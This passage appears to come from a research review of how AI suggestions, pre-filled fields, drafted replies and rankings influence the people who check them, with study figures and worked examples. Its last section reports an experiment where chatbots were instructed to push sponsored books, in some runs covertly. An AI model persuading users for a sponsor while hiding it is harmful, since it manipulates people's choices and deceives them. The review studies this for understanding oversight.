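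Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Sceptical workers accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Their advantage in accuracy would probably shrink if fewer of the suggestions were wrong. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about sceptical people might explain the difference. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers had attitude scores. The rest performed much like the people who viewed AI favourably, so a group recruited without regard to attitudes may be fairly trusting of AI.

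The researchers wrote the supposed AI output by hand and modelled its errors on those language models had made in an earlier project. This let them control every error, but the detection rates measure how well people check figures labelled as AI output, not how well a particular system works with a reviewer. Nobody checked the same figures under another label, so the experiment can't show whether the "AI" label affected how people checked. It also had no group without suggestions, so it couldn't measure a default effect.

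### Suggested labels for subjective material

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara made both of these comparisons in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). The published abstract reports 7,000 annotations by 350 annotators (people who label data), while a preprint gives 410 annotators. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and health in New York. The 20 possible labels included "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

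One group saw no suggestions, another saw a list headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list described as coming from AI. A fourth group saw GPT-4's suggested labels already highlighted in the answer form, which was the version closest to a pre-filled field.

People took longer with the suggestions. They spent 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 66 seconds with highlighted labels and about 78 seconds with either list. The groups given suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness, which may account for the extra time. These groups reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but failed simple comprehension questions about as often as everyone else.

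Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. With suggestions, it chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. Treating the unaided 40% as x in the pull formula and full acceptance as d gives a weight of about 0.7 to 0.8, which means people accepted most of the suggested labels that an unaided crowd would have left out. They found the list about as helpful whether or not they were told it came from AI.

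The majority vote probably enlarged the change. If five people each independently have a 45% chance of choosing a particular label, at least three of them will choose it about 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, the majority will choose it about 84% of the time, so a 25-percentage-point shift in individual answers becomes a 43-point shift in the result. Voting is good at removing mistakes that people make independently, but it can't remove one that all five took from the same suggestion.

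Agreement between annotators, which researchers often treat as evidence that a label is reliable, is also a poor sign of quality when everyone sees the same AI labels. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and on 38% when the labels were highlighted. Much of the agreement on highlighted labels came from showing everyone the same answer.

The shift would have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. Without suggestions, crowdworkers found only four excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, making this the rarest of the personal motives. With a list of suggestions, the number rose to 19, tied with the second most common motive. The higher count could be right, because people with 20 labels to consider can overlook one, and GPT-4's suggestions may have reminded them of it. But the crowdworkers had no connection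 to the community, and a local health worker might have rejected more of the suggestions.

### Why suggested labels flatter the model

Developers test a language model by comparing its labels with a reference set that people produced. If those people started from the model's own suggestions, the reference set contains some of the model's mistakes, and the test counts them as correct answers.

A common score for this comparison is F1, which penalises a model both for labels that aren't in the reference set and for reference labels that it missed:

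F1 = 2 × labels in common / (model's labels + reference labels)

Suppose a model and an unaided crowd each apply a label to 20 excerpts, with eight excerpts in common. Measured against the crowd's labels, the model scores 2 × 8 / (20 + 20) = 0.40. A second crowd then reviews the model's 20 labels. It keeps the eight and also accepts nine of the other twelve. Because it focuses on the suggestions, it finds only six of the twelve excerpts that the first crowd labelled and the model missed. The reference set now has 23 labels, 17 of which match the model's, so the same model labels score 2 × 17 / (20 + 23) = 0.79.

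Schroeder and colleagues found a similar-sized increase from a slightly higher starting point. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 when measured against the labels of an unaided crowd and 0.79 against those of a crowd that had seen its suggestions. When they repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1, another language model, Llama's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's score on one label, trust in community organisations, rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

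Part of the increase could be legitimate, if the suggestions helped people notice labels that applied. The inflated score can't show how large that part is, because better reference labels and more deference to the model would both raise it. Separating these effects requires reference labels from people who have not seen the model's output.

Testing a different model from the one that suggested the labels may not remove the bias. Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's, higher than either model scored against the unaided crowd's. If two models tend to make the same choices, labels that people accept from one are likely to inflate the other's score too. Developers may also use the reviewed labels to train a later model, which can pass the bias on to it.

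### 150 unedited audit reports

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied people reviewing longer AI output. They asked 71 students at an American university to make a shopping assistant fail, for example by getting it to recommend something unsafe. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI tools. One tool proposed messages to send to the assistant, another flagged possible failures in its replies, and the third drafted a three- or four-sentence report that the student could edit before submitting.

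Students submitted 160 reports with the drafting tool available, and 150 of them contained no edits. For exchanges the second tool had flagged as failures, the students' category matched the tool's in 264 of 275 cases (96%), and their severity rating matched in 81%.

Like any acceptance rate, this one could mean that reviewers checked carelessly or that the drafts were good. Park and colleagues had no independent assessment of the drafts and planted no errors in them, so the number of edits can't show which explanation is right.

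The students were likely to neglect the reports because they had only 12 minutes to find as many failures as they could, so polishing a report left less time for the next attempt. They also had little at stake if a report was wrong. One student said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Others complained that the tool flagged harmless replies.

The students do not seem to have accepted all of the tool's output. The tool flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges, but the students' final judgment was that only 51 attempts had succeeded. If both figures count the same kind of failure, the students disagreed with at least 224 of the flags. They may have considered the tool's verdict but left its category unchanged. The matching categories are weak evidence of deference because the students chose which types of failure to look for before the conversation began, and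 the tool may have recognised what they were trying to provoke.

The audit has the same measurement problem as GPT-4's labels. The average student's success rate rose from 4.0% without AI to 14.2% with it, but the students decided what counted as a success, and with AI they did so after seeing the tool's assessment. The increase may mean that their messages became more effective or that they became more willing to call the shopping assistant's reply a failure. Park and colleagues recommend having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. The experts should probably also avoid using the same AI system, since Gemini 2.5 models ran both the shopping assistant and the tools for auditing it.

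### Anchoring in language models

An AI system that fills in a form may be influenced by the same things as the person who reviews it. Its input can include last year's figure, an estimate in an email or a value already in the field. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 language models on 100 questions. For 60 of them, they used the classic procedure. For example, they asked a model whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asked how many it has. For the other 40, they put an irrelevant number before the question, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight.

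They asked each question 100 times per condition. For the first type, they counted a question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For the second type, the irrelevant number had to change the answer significantly and by more than 20% on average.

| Model | Anchored, relevant question first | Anchored, irrelevant number first | All questions |
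|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B), very small | 48% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning model | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3, reasoning model | 33% | 5% | 22% |

The slot machine had little effect on the larger models, but numbers that seemed relevant still influenced them, and the figures on a form nearly always seem relevant. The two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had the lowest totals. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models were anchored at least as strongly as people, but their figures suggest weaker anchoring in the larger models. GPT-4o averaged 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 0.28, below the index of 0.4 to 0.6 that they give as usual for people.

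Huang and colleagues tried remedies on two smaller models. Telling the models to think carefully did not help. Having them first set out a standard for their answer and then reconsider cut the share of anchored questions from 35% to 25% in one model but left it at about 40% in the other.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) calculated the probability that six models assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, because sampled answers can hide small shifts. Higher anchors mostly shifted probability towards higher answers, by amounts that differed widely between models. The paper left the well-known question about African countries out of its rankings because the models might have learned the published experiment from their training data. The largest model, Llama-2-7B, is far less capable than the systems that now fill in forms. The models that Huang and colleagues tested are also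 out of date.

### Default-following in language models

A form can also present a language model with a default. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) compared people and models on a choice with a default option. People chose that option 51% of the time when nothing marked it as the default and 88% when it was the default, an increase of 37 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose by 66 points, from 33% to 99%. Most other models were close to the human result, but Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default, which is no better as a check than always accepting it.

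Newer models still respond to defaults. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic operate a simulated online grocery shop. In each of 3,600 runs, a model chose one product from each of six categories. Preselecting a product made the models more likely to choose it. Setting reasoning to high rather than off weakened this effect, mainly in each company's larger model, but did not eliminate it. More reasoning also made the models, mainly the smaller ones, more responsive to social influence.

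Less encouragingly, *DECEPTICON* (2025) found that manipulative web designs, known as dark patterns, worked better on larger models with stronger reasoning. Both findings could hold if reasoning makes a model less likely to accept a pre-ticked box but more susceptible to persuasive content. A more capable model could then be either more or less likely to keep a default when the form also argues for it.

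The wording around a default matters too. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, two games about shared resources. In one game, a player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a common pool. The prompt already contained a choice, such as 26, followed by one of four sentences. The researchers used one sentence to tell the model that the system suggested 26, and another to tell it that 26 was shown by default and invite it to select whatever number it preferred.

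The researchers measured how much more probability a model gave to a number when it was pre-filled than when there was no default. In the token game, the average increase was positive for every default they tried, including 26, which no sensible strategy leads to. The permissive sentence reduced the effect in both games. The same model could follow a default closely under one wording and hardly at all under another. Saving effort is an unlikely explanation, since one number is about as easy for a model to produce as another. The models seem more likely to be treating the default as an implied recommendation, although a model can reproduce how people respond to recommendations without inferring that the default is one.

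Montero-Porras and colleagues also found stronger effects when the default conflicted with the model's usual choice, and weaker ones when the model had three options instead of 31. Both results follow partly from how the team measured the effect. A default can add at most 0.3 to the probability of an option that starts at 0.7, but it can add 0.98 to one that starts at 0.02. With fewer options, each one tends to start with a higher probability, which leaves less room for an increase.

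These experiments differ considerably from preparing a tax return. The games were single decisions, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT models to read their probabilities. In the grocery shop, following a default may do no harm if the user has no preference between two products. But a field on a form has a right answer, and a model that has the invoices might find it regardless of the pre-filled value.

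If the number in the field does influence the model, the reviewer could be misled twice. Suppose an assistant would propose 4,000 from the taxpayer's invoices alone, but the field already contains the tax office's figure of 3,000. If the assistant gives that figure a weight of 0.4, it proposes 3,600. The taxpayer then sees two figures below 4,000 and may take the assistant's as independent evidence that her income was lower than she remembered, although it was partly based on the office's. Researchers could measure the field's influence by giving an assistant the same invoices with the field empty and with different values in it, which none of these tests did.

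## When AI drafts the text and a person signs it

An AI draft can influence the person who signs it in three ways. It determines which points come up, it supplies sentences that can remain after she edits the rest, and it can change what she believes about the subject.

The first two effects are easiest to see in clinicians' replies to patients. Many hospitals let patients write to their doctor through a website or app called a patient portal. In some portals, a language model reads the message and parts of the patient's record, then drafts a reply for a clinician to edit and send. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use such tools.

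### Questions the draft doesn't ask

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The AI-drafted reply was that the drug might require some adjustment to her diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A clinician who checked only whether each sentence of the draft was true could approve it without thinking of pregnancy.

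The example comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. The table shows how often each kind of content appeared.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
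| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |

The drafts usually gave an assessment and a plan, whereas clinicians often asked for more information first. When a draft omits a question, the reviewing clinician has no text to correct. She has to think of the question herself, after reading an answer that makes it seem unnecessary.

The gap is probably smaller in practice. The drafts in the table came from three small models with minimal instructions. A prompt that listed the kinds of content a reply might need raised the share of drafts with symptom questions from 2% to 26%. Paid clinicians wrote many of the comparison replies using the same list as a guide, so the share of ordinary replies with symptom questions may be lower than 36%.

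People editing AI drafts seem to cut more than they add. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, using methods that included writing from scratch and editing GPT-4o drafts. When the surgeons edited drafts directly, they made 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and only 14 additions. The drafts were about four times as long as the answers the surgeons wrote themselves, so there was more to delete, and the counts don't prove that the surgeons overlooked omissions.

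### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in such drafts. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

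According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Medical Economics reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five noticed a problem with a child's diagnosis.

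Some physicians also edited a faulty draft without correcting its error. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four must have changed something else and left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of review would have counted these replies as reviewed.

Biro and colleagues suggest that one explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The other 14 drafts contained no planted error, which may have made the physicians less watchful, and 90% of them said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance. But every physician received drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the same problems without them. A doctor starting from an empty page could also overlook ketoacidosis, though she would be less likely to copy a misspelled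 drug name.

The study of eye surgeons compared edited AI drafts with answers written from scratch. Other surgeons in the study, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. They rated 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of the edited drafts.

Yet the surgeons also kept some advice they would not have written. One draft told patients that they could wash their hair in the bath a week after surgery. A surgeon who normally tells patients to wait two weeks didn't change this because it was "not completely wrong". The raters might have been equally tolerant, so their scores don't rule out that the drafts replaced the surgeons' judgment on particular points, even if the drafts improved the answers on average.

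### Why clinicians ignore many drafts and still miss errors

Clinicians seem much less willing to accept drafts in daily work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used the drafts only 19.4% of the time from October 2023 to August 2024.

The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. The 19.4% figure presumably covers only answered messages, because if it were a share of all drafts, clinicians would have used a draft for nearly every reply they sent.

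Other hospitals report a similar pattern. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three early pilots in which clinicians used between 12% and 20% of drafts. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied clinicians at a Dutch hospital who could start from an AI draft or a blank reply. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. Only 43% of the replies started from a draft, or about a quarter of the total, matched it by 10% or more. But replies below that threshold still had a median word overlap of 58% on a second measure, compared with 16% for replies started blank. Some drafts that appear to have been discarded may therefore have contributed a good deal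 of wording.

Clinicians can reject most drafts and still miss most errors because they can tell at a glance that a draft is too long or answers the wrong question, but not that its vaccination advice is out of date. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians had to review and edit every draft, whereas clinicians using the live systems could ignore a draft and write their own reply.

Suppose an AI drafts replies to 1,000 patient messages, and 50 of the drafts contain an error that isn't obvious. If clinicians use 20% of the drafts, for reasons unrelated to the errors, they use ten of the faulty ones. If they miss two thirds of the errors, about seven reach patients. If better wording raised use to 60%, about 20 would. The risk per draft used is about one in 30 in both cases, so low use reduces the number of errors that reach patients but isn't evidence that clinicians check more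 carefully.

The result would be better if clinicians rejected faulty drafts more often than sound ones. They might, because they know their patients, unlike the physicians in the simulation, and their mistakes have real consequences. But the New York and Dutch studies measured use, wording and time rather than errors in the messages sent, so they don't show whether clinicians do this.

### When editing takes longer than writing

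A draft saves typing but adds reading. The Dutch hospital's records show how these can cancel out.

| Median | Blank reply | Started from draft, under 10% match | Started from draft, 10% match or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 54 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Time writing or editing | 88 seconds | 100 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total time | 157 seconds | 171 seconds | 153 seconds |
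| Length of the reply sent | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

Clinicians who kept more of the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing than those who started from scratch, but 19 more seconds before they began. The total times did not differ significantly. Because clinicians chose when to use a draft, the messages in the three columns may have differed in difficulty.

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by randomly assigning 52 physicians in San Diego to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, with another 70 physicians for comparison. They found that access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, but did not significantly change the time spent replying.

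The eye surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer and 28 seconds to review a draft and make any edits. But they edited only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took an average of 50 seconds, about as long as writing an answer. The other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds each, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts the surgeons didn't change.

Researchers at Dartmouth warn that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing replies themselves. This is a projection, since the researchers have not yet timed physicians at work. They estimated the amount of editing by matching sentences in a draft with sentences in a clinician's own reply. They scored the match with F1, the measure used to test GPT-4's labels, applied here to sentences instead of labels.

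Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the share of editing work that a draft saves. Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's own reply would have four, and two match. The score is 2 × 2 / (10 + 4), or 0.29. To turn the draft into her reply, the clinician has to delete eight sentences and add two. Those ten changes are 29% fewer than the 14 needed to delete the whole draft and write the whole reply. With a blank page, she would only have to write four sentences, so a draft can have a positive score and still create work.

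The best commercial model in the comparison scored 0.26, while another clinician's reply, used as a draft, scored 0.24. Much of the mismatch therefore reflects ordinary differences between clinicians. The method also assumes that a clinician keeps editing until the draft says exactly what she would have written, meaning that the draft has zero pull. This is unrealistic. The surgeon who left in the advice about washing hair saved himself an edit by accepting a recommendation he would not have made.

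Drafts that save no time can still be worthwhile if they make the work less tiring. In one pilot reviewed by Hu and colleagues, clinicians spent as long on messages as before but reported a lower workload and less exhaustion.

### Wording that survives editing

Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce two replies that show what physicians keep from AI drafts. In one, the draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the opening sentence about the patient's knee but replaced the advice, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an acute injury.

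In the other, the draft included an offer to prescribe a new dose of a drug. The physician replaced this with questions to the patient about the dose's strength and side effects, but kept the greeting, the remark about a billing problem, the good wishes for a trip to Thailand and the order of the topics.

Both replies ended with a statement that the physician had "reviewed and edited" the automatically generated text. The system added this statement by default, so it was itself pre-filled and would have been the same even if the physician had barely read the message.

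Evidence from outside medicine shows how incorrect details remain in AI drafts after people edit them. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to write audio description, the narration that tells blind and low-vision audiences what a video shows. Each participant described one short video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four others. Two of the drafts came from a model told only to describe the scene, and two came from a system that also followed professional guidelines.

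On the easier videos, participants took about 38 minutes when writing from scratch, 30 with the basic drafts and 14 with the better ones. They kept far more of the better drafts, as would be expected if those drafts needed fewer changes. But they also kept some errors. A draft for an origami video described a 45-degree turn of the paper when the video showed 90 degrees, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. Only two of 15 revised a description that put a circle in the wrong part of a neuron.

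A cooking video is a clearer test of what a draft leaves out, because some participants described it without a draft. Both drafts omitted the on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder.

| Starting point | Participants who included the baking powder |
|---|---|
| Blank page | 14 of 16 |
| Better draft | 5 of 8 |
| Basic draft | 1 of 6 |

The numbers are small, but the people editing the drafts seem to have carried over the omission. Do and colleagues suggest that participants with the basic draft were too busy with its other problems to notice what was missing. If so, improving a draft can help people fill in obvious omissions. The better draft did not solve the problem of the 45-degree turn, which looked plausible and had to be checked closely against the video.

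A draft can also influence sentences that people write themselves. One participant, describing a clip from the film *Tangled*, added a description of Rapunzel hiding but called her "the woman", as the basic draft had. This is weaker evidence than the baking powder example, because nobody described that clip from scratch, so the participant might have used the same words without the draft.

### Biased suggestions and the writer's own opinion

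People may keep a sentence an AI suggested without believing it. To find out whether these suggestions also affect beliefs, researchers have to ask people for their opinions after they finish writing, when the suggestions are no longer on the screen.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions participants gave in a survey afterwards. The posts may have changed because participants accepted convenient wording, but that can't directly explain their survey answers.

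Earlier research focused on the text itself. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews when the suggestions skewed positive, and more negative ones when they skewed negative. In another experiment, AI suggestions led Indian writers to describe their own festivals and food in more generic or exoticised terms. These results show that suggestions can change what people write, but they don't show whether the writers' views changed too.

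Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) built on the work of Jakesch and colleagues in two preregistered experiments published in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. Participants wrote about social issues with an autocomplete tool that suggested text favouring one side. Their attitudes afterwards moved towards that side, and most did not notice the tool's bias.

In the experiments, people who read similar arguments as static text shifted less than people who received them as suggestions while writing. Exposure to the arguments therefore explains only part of the effect.

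Warnings did not reduce the shift, whether participants saw them before or after writing. This is evidence against implied endorsement as the main explanation, because people who followed the suggestions out of trust in the assistant should have relied on them less after learning it was biased. A general warning may also be hard to apply. A writer who knows the tool is biased still has to work out which ideas in her paragraph came from it, and a warning after she finishes comes too late to change how she thought about the question while writing.

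Like the taxpayers' reported average of 3,700, an average shift doesn't show whether many people moved slightly or a few changed their minds.

### Do writers persuade themselves?

One explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe a position by arguing for it. A writer who accepts a suggested phrase, completes it with an example from her own life and edits it into her own style may remember the argument as hers. She would then have less reason to question it than if it had come from someone else.

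*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a process that fits this account. The interface draws writers' attention to the AI's suggestions while they are still forming ideas, and when they personalise the text, they work the AI's framing into their own reasoning and experience. The paper states that its evidence is not strictly causal.

The comparison with static text supports the self-persuasion explanation, but the two conditions differ in more than who seems to have written the argument. A suggestion appears just when the writer is looking for something to say, and she has to decide whether to use it, so she may pay more attention to it than to a paragraph she has been asked to read. It can also make one side of the issue come to mind first, as defaults do in query theory. Either process could change her opinion even if she rejected the suggestion and never argued for it.

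Another possibility is that she wants her answers to be consistent. Having just written that social media is good for society, she may give a similar answer in the survey without having changed her mind. Presenting the survey as a separate study some days later would make this less likely.

Comparing people who accepted many suggestions with people who accepted few would not show whether the suggestions changed anyone's opinion. Suppose half of the writers rate social media at 4 out of 5 before they start, the other half rate it at 2, and the assistant suggests text arguing that social media is good. The first group accepts most of the suggestions because they already agree, and the second group rejects most. Even if nobody's opinion changes, the first group will still give an average rating of 4 afterwards and the second group will give 2.

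Researchers could instead randomly assign writers either to put each suggestion into their own words or to see it at the same point and judge only whether it was relevant. If self-persuasion is the main cause, the first group should shift more. If attention is enough, the two groups should shift by similar amounts. The existing results are consistent with self-persuasion, but they don't separate its effect from that of attention.

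### How long the change lasts

The attitude surveys came after the writing task, so they show that a shift can outlast the suggestions, but not that it lasts for weeks. How long it lasts probably depends on the topic. *When Stereotypes GTG* distinguishes implicit biases, which are hard to change for long, from weaker attitudes, which respond more readily to new information. An opinion that an assistant can easily change may also change back when the writer hears the other side.

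Even a brief shift could matter if the writer sends a letter or makes a decision before it fades. Repeated use could have a different effect from a single experiment. One of the eye surgeons said of the AI's answers, "It changes our mindset." This is an impression rather than a measurement, and the surgeons used the drafts in only two sessions. Researchers could test it by asking doctors to answer the same questions without drafts, once before they start using them and again several months later. If the surgeon who used to tell patients to wait two weeks then wrote one week, the drafts would have changed his advice even when he wrote without them.

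## When AI ranks or recommends the options

An AI system that ranks or recommends options can influence a person's choice through which options it includes, their order, how it describes them and what it asked her before making the list. She still sees several options and makes the choice herself, so she appears to have more freedom than a clinician editing a single AI draft.

### Five candidates for one job

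Suppose a manager needs a payroll clerk. An AI system goes through the applications and shows her five people.

| Candidate | Payroll experience | Accuracy test | Can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 9 years | 82% | In three months |
| Bianca | 6 years | 91% | In one month |
| Carl | 5 years | 92% | In two months |
| Dina | 2 years | 97% | In one month |
| Erik | 1 year | 78% | Now |

If she read all five files with equal care, she would choose Bianca. The system could change her choice in any of four ways and still leave her free to pick anyone on the screen.

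The AI could leave Bianca out and show another applicant in her place. The manager would then probably choose Carl, without knowing that someone she would have preferred had applied.

The AI could also change the order of the applicants, which is placement. Suppose the manager is busy, so she reads from the top and stops at the first person with at least five years' experience and a score above 90%. Bianca and Carl both qualify, so she hires whichever of them comes first. In a list of 200 applicants, placing someone near the end can have the same effect as leaving them out, because few managers would read that far.

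Third, the system could change the descriptions. It could write that Bianca "has worked in payroll" and that Carl "has five years of hands-on payroll experience and scored 92% for accuracy". Neither statement is false, but a manager who doesn't open the files will think Carl is the stronger candidate.

Finally, the system could affect the ranking by choosing what to ask before it makes the list. The manager cares most about accuracy, nearly as much about experience and very little about the start date. If the system asks whether experience or an early start matters more, she says experience, and it puts Ahmed first. If it asks whether accuracy or an early start matters more, she says accuracy, and it puts Dina first. She answers honestly in both cases, and each ranking fits her answer.

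### Search rankings and opinions

Most of the older evidence is about placement in search results. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments in which results that favoured one political candidate shifted the preferences of undecided voters. They called this the search engine manipulation effect. One experiment took place during an election in India. According to Brookings' *Can search results swing an election*, voters were about 12% more likely to favour a candidate after seeing results that promoted them, and 99.3% of participants were unaware of the manipulation. Brookings cautions that the effect may vary among undecided voters, and that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, a 2017 replication by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, found a shift of 39.0% and attributed the effect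 largely to the order of the results.

Epstein and Li (2024) tested other topics in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, using data collected in 2016. For one of their three experiments, they recruited 378 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about artificial intelligence. Participants read a short case for AI and a short case against it, gave their opinion, and then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages, six to a screen. One group saw the pages sorted from most favourable to AI to most critical, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw favourable and critical pages alternate.

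Epstein and Li report that biased rankings increased the number of people who chose the favoured view by 25.0% in the AI experiment, 30.9% in the one on fracking and 17.8% in the one on whether people are born gay. These percentages are relative to the number who held the view beforehand, so they are larger than the shift in the whole group. In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people who saw a biased ranking chose the favoured view before searching and 155 did afterwards, a rise from 50% to 63%, or about 13 percentage points.

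About 38% of those 246 people noticed the bias, far more than in India, but noticing doesn't necessarily protect people. In an earlier American experiment described by Epstein and Li, the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias shifted even further than the rest. This doesn't show that noticing made the shift larger, because people who read more of the results might be more likely both to notice the bias and to change their minds.

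A ranking of web pages probably changes opinions mainly by changing what people read. If results are sorted by viewpoint, someone who opens only those on the first screen reads only one side. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) supports this explanation. Its participants saw results in either the most or the least biased order, and the bias helped predict changes of opinion only among those who clicked at least one link. However, people who click may also be more open to persuasion.

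The effect doesn't always appear. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) found that the level of bias in the rankings did not affect how people's attitudes on debated topics changed, but the arrangement of the results did affect how far down the list people went.

### Choosing a book from search or from a chatbot

A chatbot that recommends products can both rank and describe them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effects of ranking and description separately. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, but after the experiment the researchers couldn't supply the e-books and paid them the price instead.

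The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored. Participants in the search group saw ten books per page, with the two sponsored ones at the top. The other participants talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot searched the catalogue and showed books in a row that participants could swipe through, with the sponsored book first.

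In one chat group, the model described every book neutrally. In another, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third group got the same persuasion, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. In the last, the model had instructions to persuade people and to hide that.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any promotion | Detection score |
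|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, people who ignored the promotion would have picked one about 20% of the time, whatever their taste. This gives a baseline for measuring the promotion's pull, which is hard to get for pre-filled values. With x = 20% and d = 100%, the weight w is 0.03 for placement in search and about 0.5 for persuasion in chat.

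Placement alone therefore added little. The share was 22.4% in the search group, which was not significantly above 20%, and 26.8% in the neutral chat group, which was. The difference between the two groups was not significant, but its interval runs from about −4 to 13 percentage points, so chat could still make placement somewhat more effective. Instructing the model to persuade had a much larger effect, raising the share by 34 points even though the sponsored book came first in both chat groups. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

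The results may differ from those of the search experiments because the tasks differed. Epstein and Li's participants had to open pages and read them to form an opinion on an unfamiliar topic, so the order of the results determined much of the evidence they saw. Someone choosing a novel can judge several books from their descriptions on one screen, and a frequent reader already knows what she likes. The book rankings were also less biased, since Salvi and colleagues moved random books to the top, while Epstein and Li sorted the whole list by viewpoint. Neither study tested these explanations.

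### How the chatbot described the books

Salvi and colleagues compared the model's descriptions of sponsored and other books, using three language models to identify persuasive techniques. They counted a technique only if all three agreed it was present. When the model was openly persuading people, it used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. It also linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often, and its descriptions of them were 67 words longer on average. It rarely made claims that contradicted the catalogue.

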